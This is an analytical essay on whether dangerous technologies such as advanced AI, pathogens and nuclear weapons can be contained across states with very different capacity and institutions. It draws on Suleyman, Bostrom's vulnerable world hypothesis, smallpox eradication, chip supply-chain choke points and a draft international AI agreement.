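# Can Dangerous Technology Be Contained Across Very Different National Institutions?

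## What containment asks of states, and how much states differ

Containing a technology means keeping it under control through technical, legal and social measures that work together. Governments have tried this with nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, dangerous pathogens and the gases that thin the ozone layer, and many people now want something similar for advanced artificial intelligence. Containment across borders depends on many governments applying the same limits at home. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, that this is difficult and that governments want both to lead in new technologies and to restrain them. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, Suleyman (2023) conceded that even this difficult situation assumes a best case of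 "strong, reasonably competent, cohesive (liberal democratic) nation-states" that coordinate well with one another.

Suleyman uses "containment" to mean a set of interlocking guardrails, from engineering to law, that leave people able to steer a technology. He reserves the stricter sense of a sealed box for a few cases, such as rogue malware or an engineered pathogen. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) lists treaties, licensing and audits among the guardrails, and a ban is another possible measure. Suleyman expects containment both to check a technology's spread and to deal with the consequences of whatever spreads anyway.

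Even guardrails require a great deal from governments. The framework Suleyman describes would cover technology giants, armies, small university groups and start-ups. According to SuperSummary's study guide to his book, *The Coming Wave*, the rules would also have to work coherently throughout the world.

The burden on states depends on the technology. Suleyman asks whether a technology has one use or many, whether it consists of physical objects or information, how fast its price is falling, whether safe substitutes exist, and how much advantage it gives a state over its rivals. The ban on CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, was feasible partly because cheaper and safer alternatives existed. Chemical weapons give an army little that it cannot get by other means. AI has many uses and could bring large economic and military gains, so a government that tries to limit it must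 regulate far more people, against stronger incentives, than one that guards a handful of reactors.

Reviewers of the book doubted that governments could manage containment. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Coming Wave*, judged most of the book's ten proposed steps largely unattainable because of bureaucracy and cost. In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs asked whether any nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development worldwide. These doubts apply to governments in general, but much also depends on the particular government.

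### Capacity, regime type and cohesion

Suleyman's "best case" combines three properties that often do not occur together. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through staff, money, courts and control of territory. Regime type is whether a country's government is democratic or autocratic. Social cohesion is the extent to which a country's groups and political factions accept a common authority and hold together under strain. Cohesion is the hardest to measure. The Fund for Peace, a research organisation, assesses it in the Fragile States Index by looking at the security forces, splits among elites and grievances between groups, according to Wikipedia's *List of countries by Fragile States Index*. The World Bank's *Worldwide Governance Indicators* have separate scores for government effectiveness, voice and accountability, and political stability, which correspond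 roughly to the three properties.

Lorch and Ziaja (2025), in *The Return of International War and Rising Deficits in State Legitimacy*, sorted states with data running to 2024. Their scale for authority covers the state's monopoly on force, which they judged from battle deaths on its own soil, homicides and expert opinion. Capacity is the ability to implement policy, and they measured it through clean water, child mortality, school enrolment and basic administration. Legitimacy is the population's consent to the state's rule, or at least tolerance of it; here they used human rights scores, censorship and the number of citizens who obtain asylum abroad. They did not add the results together, because strength in one function need not make up for weakness in another. Four countries show the spread:

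| Country | Authority | Capacity | Legitimacy | Share of all states with this pattern, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | high | high | high | 18% |
| China | medium | medium | low | 20% |
| Ghana | medium | low | medium | 13% |
| Somalia | low | low | low | 8% |

Legitimacy in this sense differs from regime type, and Lorch and Ziaja caution against using their data to track moves between democracy and autocracy. They did compare their groups with the regime categories of V-Dem, a democracy research institute at the University of Gothenburg, which classed every state in China's group as an autocracy. Ghana, where voters have repeatedly replaced the governing party, has less capacity than China. Hungary in 2024 is a clearer example. V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy, but Lorch and Ziaja found that it performed well on both authority and capacity.

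A state with high capacity can still lose cohesion. The United States has large, expert regulatory agencies, yet Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026) found that the country's political instability had worsened by 38.5 per cent and that violent demonstrations had risen substantially. The instability figure is more relevant to containment than the country's overall rank of 134th, because a limit on technology has to outlast the government that accepted it. The overall rank is a poor guide to cohesion, since it also reflects such things as military strength.

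A single ranking hides these differences. The World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025), based on surveys of households and legal experts, gave Ghana 0.54 and China 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, although China has more capacity by Lorch and Ziaja's measure. The index combines eight factors, including one for regulatory enforcement and several for limits on government power, so a state that enforces its rules firmly but faces few such limits can score in the middle. Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, scores much higher. The Straits Times' *S'pore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (2026) reported that Singapore ranked first for order and security and second for absence of corruption, in a year when its civic freedoms shrank.

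General capacity may also be the wrong thing to measure. Lorch and Ziaja place Russia in a group with low capacity, yet Russia maintains one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. A state can be bad at delivering clean water and still guard a few dozen sites well. The ability to guard sites probably matters more while a technology exists at only a few of them, but general administrative capacity matters again once the technology has reached thousands of firms.

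On any of these measures, only a minority of states fit Suleyman's best case. The share of states that do well on all three of Lorch and Ziaja's scales fell from 23 per cent in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2024. The OECD's *Multidimensional Fragility Dashboard* (2026) rates the fragility of 61 of 177 countries and territories as high or extreme, meaning they face serious risks without the means to absorb them. About 2 billion people, a quarter of humanity, live in those places, according to the OECD's *States of Fragility 2025* (2025). The Indian Express' *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026) reports that scores fell in 62 per cent of countries in the World Justice Project's 2026 results, the ninth consecutive year of overall decline. The United States ranked 30th, China 92nd and Russia 121st.

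### From a treaty to a data centre

An international rule must pass through several steps before it affects what anyone does in a laboratory or data centre. Governments agree on a text, and each state then ratifies it, formally accepting that the agreement binds it. In many countries a treaty places no duty on private companies until the legislature passes a law, so national law comes next. An agency then has to license and inspect the people who carry out the activity, and somebody has to punish those who break the rule. The steps from national law onward are called national implementation.

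Suppose governments agreed to license large computing clusters. Anyone running a cluster above a certain size would have to register it, report every large training run (the computation that produces an AI model) and admit inspectors. No such treaty exists; the example only shows where the process might break down.

In a capable democracy such as Australia, most of the difficulty would come before the law took effect. Ministers might sign the agreement and then lose an election. Firms would lobby over the size threshold, and legislators would ask why a foreign competitor had a longer transition period. Once the law was in force, the regulator could hire engineers, compare a site's electricity use with the hardware its owner had declared, and take a company to court for hiding a cluster, although the company could appeal and might win.

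A capable autocracy could move through the early stages faster. Its leaders can ratify and legislate with little open opposition, and its officials can close a private data centre without waiting for a judge. But the licence might not apply to the state's own machines. Suleyman describes Chinese AI policy as having two tracks, a regulated civilian one and a "freewheeling military-industrial one", and reports that Western defence and policy insiders see no meaningful barriers on the security side. Those insiders work for China's rivals, so their view deserves somewhat less weight. Democracies also tend to keep military projects outside civilian regulation, but they have more people who can notice a breach and publicise it. The World Justice Project counts independent auditors, courts, legislatures and a free press among the checks on a government. Where these are missing, foreigners must depend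 on their own inspectors or spies.

A weak state might also pass the law quickly, perhaps by copying an international organisation's draft. But it might have no engineers who can tell a licensed cluster from an oversized one, and no police who can safely reach the site. Afghanistan ranked 137th of 143 for regulatory enforcement and 140th for order and security in the 2026 rule of law rankings, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Ranks 142nd in 2026 Rule of Law Index* (2026). In such a state, the likely result is paper compliance, where the law exists but nobody applies it. This may do no harm for years, because a country with an unreliable electricity supply is unlikely to have a giant computing cluster. The lack of inspectors begins to matter only when somebody builds one there to escape a regulator elsewhere.

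Laboratories are a harder case because poor countries need them to diagnose patients and trace outbreaks. The National Academies' *Developing Norms for the Provision of Biological Laboratories in Low-Resource Contexts* (2019), a workshop record, explains that high-containment research is better and safer in richer settings. But a rule that closed every site below the highest standard would weaken the world's ability to detect epidemics as well as end some dangerous work.

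### Why a state falls short

Some states sign in good faith but cannot comply because they lack inspectors, laboratories, money or control of the relevant territory. Somalia, for example, would have trouble enforcing a licence requirement for computing clusters even if every minister supported it.

Other states can comply but prefer not to. The technology may offer military or commercial gains, or the government may suspect that its rivals are cheating. As Suleyman writes, "Advantage and control point in opposing directions." High state capacity doesn't solve this problem, because a more capable state is also better at building the forbidden technology and hiding it.

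A third obstacle is that an agreement may require something a state's constitution forbids. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, so a right for foreign inspectors to enter a private data centre without notice could fail in court unless a judge had issued a warrant. A federal constitution may leave the subject to provinces that did not sign the agreement. An order to destroy privately owned chips may oblige the government to compensate their owners. These problems are worst where courts are strong, even though strong courts also make a licence worth having. Negotiators can often avoid such conflicts, for example by building a warrant procedure into the inspection rules, if they find them before the text is final.

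It is hard to tell from outside whether a state is unable to enforce containment or unwilling to. A ministry that has carried out no inspections in three years may have no engineers, or it may have orders to leave a certain site alone. Governments that don't want to act have an incentive to blame a lack of money or constitutional limits. The difference matters because money and training help a state that lacks inspectors, but not one that has ordered its inspectors not to inspect.

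### What would count as success

Some people who call containment impossible mean that it can never prevent every violation, while many who defend it claim only that it delays violations or makes them fewer and less harmful. Suppose that each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99 per cent chance of getting through a year without a serious breach, independently of the others. The chance of a year with no breach anywhere would be about 14 per cent. If only ten countries were able to commit the breach, the chance would be about 90 per cent, and the first breach would come after roughly ten years on average. The true odds would not match these figures exactly, because real cheats look for the weakest country. Still, a system that fails almost at once by the strict standard may do quite well by the looser one.

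Suleyman uses both standards, judging nuclear weapons by something close to the strict one and AI by the more modest one. He grants that states have used nuclear weapons only twice, in 1945, and that arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. He still concludes that the weapons "have never been truly contained", pointing to the thousands of deployed warheads, the near misses and the countries that want nuclear weapons of their own. On AI, in a passage from his book quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that controls can slow the wave of new technology for a while in some areas, and that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". By that standard, the nuclear record is a considerable achievement. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, a reply to Suleyman, sets a still lower standard and argues that the damage may be all that anyone can contain.

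The right standard for containment depends on how much harm a single breach does and whether it can be undone. One factory that keeps making CFCs adds a little to a problem that the rest of the world is reducing, and inspectors can close it later. A contagious engineered pathogen, or a dangerous AI model that anyone can copy, may be impossible to recall after one release. Delaying that release still has some value if people use the time to prepare vaccines or repair vulnerable software, but if no defence is in prospect, delay only postpones the harm.

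There are four views in this debate. The first is that every state must comply, which Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer have defended by arguing that a regime for AI can have no gaps. The second, which Suleyman has also argued for, is that a few capable states are enough if they control the choke points of production. The third is that the rest of the world can help or press weaker states to meet a common standard. The fourth is that societies should prepare for the technology to spread. Their supporters disagree about how many countries have to comply, whether states fall short because they lack the means or the will, whether outside pressure changes practice or only the law, whether democracies or autocracies follow such rules better, and who acts when a state breaks them.

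## The view that every state must comply

If anyone can copy a dangerous AI model at almost no cost, limits that apply in most countries may protect nobody. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued on these grounds in *The AI Power Paradox* that the governance of AI "can have no gaps". Meta's Llama-1 model had leaked online within days of its release that year, and they expected free equivalents of the leading laboratories' best models to appear two or three years after the originals. They added that governments might stop a rival from buying the chips to train a powerful model, but could do little to stop a model from spreading once it had been trained, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

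They concluded that AI governance should be "impermeable", and used climate change to explain why. One country's emissions cuts still help if another country does nothing, but the safety of AI depends on the worst-governed country, company or technology, because a single "breakout" algorithm could do enormous damage. The rules would therefore have to cover the whole globe and the whole supply chain, from chip factories to the people who use the software. They would also have to make it easy enough to join and damaging enough to leave that every country joins and stays.

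The institutions Bremmer and Suleyman propose are looser than their principle of impermeability. They want a scientific panel like the one that advises governments on climate, an arrangement (mainly between the United States and China) to prevent an arms race, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" that could take down an extremely dangerous model or direct national authorities to do so. States would keep a final veto. Each body would need the support of "all major AI players", a much shorter list than all states. *Beyond the Paradox*, One World Trust's reply to the article, agrees that impermeability is essential but says it is unclear how Bremmer and Suleyman would achieve it.

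The case for requiring every state to comply depends on two claims, that models escape and that one escaped model can devastate the world. The Llama-1 leak is good evidence for the first claim but is not evidence for the second.

### When one gap is enough

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the most detailed account of the kind of technology that would make a single gap in compliance fatal. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass could set off a nuclear explosion. No government could have rid the world of glass and metal. A real bomb,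 by contrast, needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

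- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a grave crime.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are involved.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

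Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He then distinguishes four ways in which a technology could bring about the disaster. Mass destruction might become so easy that a few malicious people could cause it (Type-1). Powerful states might gain by using a destructive weapon, for example if whoever struck first in a nuclear war could escape retaliation (Type-2a). Many people might each do a little harm for private gain, as in a much more severe version of global warming (Type-2b). Or the technology might carry a hidden risk that even careful and well-coordinated people missed, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet (Type-0).

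Only some of these dangers require every state to comply. With severe global warming, governments can penalise polluters afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. They need a way to make enough countries adopt the rules. The temptation to strike first concerns a handful of powerful governments, and better policing inside each of them does not remove it. Bostrom suggests that such policing could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

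The requirement is strictest for a weapon that a small group could build anywhere. Bostrom's example is a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after one release. Punishment would not deter people who are willing to die, so each state would need extremely effective preventive policing. The world would also need strong governance above states, because some governments might decline to police their citizens so closely.

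Bostrom considers gentler remedies and finds them too weak. One is to reduce the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million people are willing, and the number needed is between one and a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing the willing to 500,000 helps only if more than 500,000 are needed, which is true in about 5 per cent of cases, similar to Bostrom's figure of 5 or 10 per cent. Secrecy delays the danger until somebody else makes the same discovery, and controls on materials fail if the materials are already everywhere.

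The remaining option is surveillance. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officials review whatever it flags. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

### Free countries as the gap

Under this argument, an otherwise well-governed country can count as weak. Bostrom writes that in the pathogen case, it would be unacceptable for any state to lack the machinery to prevent misuse. He imagines a state that refuses to install it because it values personal freedom too highly or because its constitution protects privacy. Even if its institutions worked admirably in other respects, he says, such a state would be "analogous to a 'failed state'" that shelters pirates and terrorists, but far more dangerous to everyone else.

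Australia and Somalia would then both be gaps, Somalia because it could not watch its population and Australia because its voters or judges might not allow it to. A capable autocracy might come closer to the standard than either. This reverses Suleyman's assumption that liberal democracies are the best case for containment. Treaty negotiators can settle some constitutional problems with a warrant procedure, but that would not solve this one, because a warrant normally requires grounds for suspicion and the Panopticon watches everybody.

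No state meets Bostrom's standard today. He notes that murder continues even in highly functional states that try hard to prevent it. Raising weak states to the level of strong ones would therefore not be enough to contain a technology of this kind. Every government would need powers that none now has. The standard is lower for most technologies that governments try to contain, because a bomb or a large AI system still takes materials and organisation that ordinary inspectors have some chance of finding.

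### Weakest links and the end of smallpox

Economists call a problem "weakest-link" when the worst performer sets the result for everyone. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three rules for how individual efforts combine into a public good, a benefit that nobody can be kept from sharing. The ordinary rule adds the efforts together. The best-shot rule counts only the largest effort, as when one country's rocket deflects an asteroid for the whole planet. The weakest-link rule counts only the smallest. If three villages guard a low island with sea walls of three, three and one metres, the island has one metre of protection.

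Hirshleifer's result was more hopeful than the name "weakest link" suggests. People provide too little of most public goods because each hopes that others will contribute. The weakest-link rule considerably reduces this problem, since anyone who holds back lowers the level for everyone, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers who contributed in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theory that free riding is lowest under this rule.

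But the theory of weakest-link goods assumes that every participant wants the good and can supply it. The economist Scott Barrett applied the theory to states in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. According to Anomaly's (2009) review of the same title, Barrett treats disease eradication as a weakest-link good and points out that a failed state can cause the effort to fail. On this reasoning, every country has an interest in the stability of all the others.

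The eradication of smallpox is the great success of this kind. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal in the late 1950s, after a Soviet proposal, but did little about it for years. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), an interview with D. A. Henderson, who ran the campaign, reports that a ten-year plan passed in 1966 with 60 votes, two more than it needed. Four earlier campaigns against other diseases had failed. Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries in 1967 and in only five by 1973.

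The smallpox eradication campaign made some of its fastest progress in West Africa, which had very poor transport and some of the least developed health services in the world. The job was simple enough for such places because the freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat and people could learn to use the new forked needle in 15 minutes or less. India had far more administrators, but reports of cases passed through a chain of offices that delayed and sometimes altered them. The campaign therefore sent 130,000 health workers to search villages and eventually every house, and they found the country's last case little more than 18 months after the first search. Ethiopia was in a civil war, and officials in Somalia refused to report cases until they had become epidemics. Health workers found the last natural case in Somalia, in the town of Merka, on 26 October 1977.

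The smallpox eradication programme nearly failed for lack of money. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, put the worldwide benefits at more than 400 times the cost. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, and although theory predicted that richer countries would gladly pay, the funds were difficult to raise. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, an essay by David Leon, puts the cost at $98 million for international donors and $200 million for countries where the disease was endemic. The United States recovers its contribution every 26 days through savings on vaccination and health care. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* reports a further difficulty that Barrett had identified earlier. The last country to eliminate a disease completes its eradication for the whole world, but weighs only the benefit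 to itself.

No authority above states compelled any of this. *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* (Bhattacharya, 2008) uses unpublished WHO papers on South Asia to show that the campaign consisted of varied local programmes, which officials had to keep renegotiating with politicians and bureaucrats at every level. India admitted foreign epidemiologists only in teams of mixed nationality. Vaccinators used force only in exceptional cases, and then they depended on local politicians, police and soldiers. Leon concludes that a global sovereign is not essential, because strong public opinion can push governments towards the same result.

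Polio is a less encouraging case. Sentinel Assam's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reported 48 cases of wild polio by late October in the last two countries where the virus is endemic. Afghanistan had 42, double its total for the previous year, and Pakistan had six. Militants in Pakistan tell parents that vaccination is a Western plot to sterilise Muslim children, and attackers have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards since the 1990s, according to The Independent's *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025*. Neither country can eliminate the virus alone. Gulf News' *WHO sees 'historic opportunity' to end polio in Pakistan* (2026) quoted a WHO regional director who called the two a "single epidemiological block". Yet cases worldwide are 99.9 per cent below their 1988 level, so the effort has had value even without reaching zero.

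Smallpox is an easier case than a dangerous technology. No government gained from having smallpox at home, whereas a government that breaks a limit on AI may gain a good deal. Searchers who missed a smallpox outbreak could also come back the following month, and their work in the field was over once the last chain of infection ended. Containing a pathogen that could kill billions would mean succeeding everywhere, all the time, for as long as anyone knew how to make it.

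### The arithmetic of many states

That requirement is very demanding when many states are involved. If each of *n* states prevents disaster with probability *p*, and their results are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. With all 193 UN members at 99 per cent, the result is the 14 per cent given earlier. Other values show how sensitive the result is:

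| States that could cause the disaster | Chance that each prevents it | Chance that all prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 193 | 99% | 14% |
| 193 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 193 | 99.995% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% |

For a 99 per cent chance that none of 193 states fails, each state's chance of failing can be no more than about 1 in 20,000. With ten states, it can be 1 in 1,000. Bostrom writes in a note that, more generally, when many actors could each take some step on their own, the chance that at least one of them does approaches certainty as their number grows.

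Some states may be more reliable than others, which affects where help does the most good. Suppose 190 states each succeed 99.99 per cent of the time and three others each succeed only 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all succeed is about 72 per cent. Making the 190 perfect would raise it to just 73 per cent, while bringing the other three up to 99 per cent would raise it to 95 per cent.

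These figures assume that states fail independently, but one cause can make many fail together, such as a flaw in safety software they all use or a war that diverts their inspectors. Failures are then concentrated in fewer but worse episodes, and the chance that no state fails rises. If the 193 states always succeeded or failed together, it would be 99 per cent instead of 14. Failures can also coincide less often than they would if they were independent. When one country tightens its rules, a company or terrorist group may move to a country that has not, making failure there more likely. If failures overlapped as little as possible, at least one of the 193 states would fail in every trial, because 100 states that each failed in a different 1 per cent of trials would cover them all. If we know only that each state is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them succeed could therefore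 be anywhere from zero to 99 per cent.

The number of states matters at least as much as their reliability. Most countries have no prospect of building a frontier AI system or a nuclear weapon soon, and determining how many must comply takes evidence that the formula doesn't provide.

### Moving power above the state

Some people conclude that separate governments cannot contain dangerous technology. Peter Khooshabeh, a scientist at the US Army's research laboratory, and Robert Underwood, an Army colonel, reviewed Suleyman's book for Joint Force Quarterly in 2025. They accepted his account of the problem but thought it conflicted with his reliance on the nation-state. They argued that if almost anyone can eventually use Chinese or American advances, no state can expect to contain them alone, and that the rivalry built into a system of sovereign states works against cooperation. They called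 for a move away from national sovereignty, through anything from "literal international government" to lesser measures in which states still give up some power. The One World Trust also wants people to explore a World Federal Government, though it calls this a distant prospect.

Either powerful multilateral institutions or one superpower dominant enough to impose an emergency plan on everyone else would satisfy Bostrom's hypothesis, without a world parliament. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes another route, in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence pulls so far ahead that it becomes a world government in practice. Neither the superpower nor the project would need other countries' consent.

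He also argues that waiting is risky because a surveillance system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. The Cold War gives little reason to expect rapid cooperation. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

A world authority would be hard to create by consent, whether or not it would be desirable, because governments that refuse inspectors are unlikely to agree to a ruler. Consent would require the same cooperation whose absence is supposed to justify the authority. Such an authority would also inherit the problem of weak states, since its officers would still have to reach laboratories in territory that the local police cannot enter.

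### The price of closing every gap

Bostrom sets out many of the dangers himself. Better tools of social control could help despots survive rebellion. Surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views, and people who know they are being recorded may stop saying anything unusual. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom says only that his hypothesis adds a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and he offers no overall verdict.

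Rival states provide a safeguard that a world government would remove. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2005 post for Econlib that a totalitarian regime must expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind freer countries, and that this exposure weakens the regime when power changes hands. If no freer country remained, the regime could shield its future leaders from those influences completely. The legal scholar Ilya Somin adds, in Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, that people harmed by a world government could not move away from it.

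The economist Robin Hanson doubts the case for taking such risks. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, complained that Bostrom looked for new benefits of stronger governance but not for new costs, because Bostrom considered the costs already well known. Hanson had also seen no data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. In an addition to the post, he quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Hanson cited the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" to argue against designing institutions around extreme and unlikely scenarios. He later wrote in *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, that he worried most about a competent world government with the wrong goals. Existing forms of government seem to him too inept to run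 the world for long.

The missing trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because a black ball could arrive without one. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Until physicists understood chain reactions, nothing in the history of explosives gave reason to expect a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima. But Nielsen, a scientist who takes the hypothesis seriously, also notes that nobody can test it in the usual way, since it concerns all the technologies that people might ever invent. Because nobody can estimate the probability of a black ball, it is hard to say how much liberty people would be justified in giving up to prevent one.

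Nielsen would be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's remedy and suspects that there are other ways out. He asks whether designers could make surveillance "provably beneficial", so that it suppressed catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have now. Nielsen notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Bostrom's related idea is a system that works only when several independent parties give permission and that reveals only what each decision requires. Such safeguards would be easiest to set up in countries that already have independent courts and auditors. A rule that covered every state would also have to work in countries that have neither, where the government could appoint all the supposedly independent parties.

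Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures, although he expects them to cover only some dangers and perhaps only for a time. These include background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of key materials and equipment. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines.

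## The view that a few capable states are enough

People who think a few capable states can contain a dangerous technology want to focus controls on whichever input is hardest to make. If only three or four countries produce it, they can set conditions for every buyer, and it matters much less whether a weak state can inspect its own laboratories. A stage of production that few firms or countries control is called a choke point. Bostrom's idea of having a few monitored companies synthesize DNA for everyone would create one, giving governments a handful of sites to watch instead of thousands of laboratories.

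Choke points can make containment easier when a country needs several suppliers to agree. Suppose a country wants its own advanced chip industry and must import three inputs, each from a different supplier that refuses 90 per cent of such requests. If the refusals are independent, the country will get all three about once in a thousand attempts. Real refusals are less independent, because pressure from the same ally often lies behind several of them. The calculation also doesn't apply to finished chips, because every earlier stage is already complete and the buyer needs only one willing seller. Controls on factories and machines should therefore hold better than controls on the chips themselves.

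### The chip supply chain

AI chips pass through several choke points. Nvidia or a competitor designs the processor. A factory then prints the design onto silicon in many layers, the finest of which require a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light. Other factories stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. Most finished chips go into large data centres, where cloud companies rent them to many users over the internet.

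| Stage | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (the first two), United States |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States, with data centres in many countries |

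Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. The Dutch government can stop a country from buying a lithography machine, and without one that country will struggle to make the best chips, however many engineers it has.

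China, the main exception, is building its own supply chain. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September 2026 that China was still behind on chip production, although its companies' models had come closer to the American ones. The article described renting as a harder loophole to close, since controls on where chips go do not stop Chinese companies from using the best American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres. Bremmer and Suleyman pointed out that chip controls also do little about models that have already leaked. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year.

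### How a supplier group works

Several countries usually share control of a choke point, and each has firms that want to sell. Exporting countries can form a supplier group, in which they agree what not to sell and to whom. The best known is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which governments set up after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The group has 48 members and decides by consensus. It is not based on a treaty, and it has no inspectors and no power to punish anyone.

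Members agree on common control lists. One list covers things designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Another covers goods that also have ordinary uses, such as precision machine tools that can shape parts for a centrifuge or a car. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence, and that government decides under its own law. For reactors and fuel, the buying country must normally accept international inspection of all its nuclear activities, as most countries have already promised to do under the nuclear treaty.

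When a government refuses a sale of dual-use goods, it tells the other members, who have agreed not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first. This guards against buyers who try one country after another. If Germany turned down a front company's order for a machine tool, a Japanese official who received the same order a month later might see nothing odd about it. The official would learn from the German notice who the buyer was. The agreement would also reassure the German firm that a competitor was unlikely to take the order.

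The system requires much less than a universal treaty does, because only exporting countries need licensing staff and customs officers who can recognise a centrifuge part. But manufacturing spreads to countries outside the supplier group. In 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member. The group can admit new suppliers, but each one is another country that might allow a dangerous sale. If each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of refusing such a sale, all the members of a four-country group would refuse it 96 per cent of the time, but all the members of a 48-country group would do so only 62 per cent of the time.

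### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues drafted a full agreement that would put the AI supply chain under joint American and Chinese control. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor did. They therefore want the limits to apply in every country, with the United States and China in charge of running them.

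The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision of the technical body that carried out the work. They could admit other powerful states later. Members outside the Council could suggest amendments and, if the Council invited them, take part in its debates. An amendment would take effect for everyone once the Council's members had agreed to it.

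The draft would ban every member from training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Many had been released openly and nobody could recall them, so for older models the draft would only limit further training to 10²³ calculations.

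Members would also have 120 days to move every large group of chips into declared buildings that inspectors could monitor. A group would count as large if it were more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working out how long a hidden group of that size would take to reach the monitored and banned levels. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so they would reach the first level in a week and the second in two years.

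Monitors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any plant they could not track would have to stop making them. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment. This is because chips become obsolete within a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country left the agreement.

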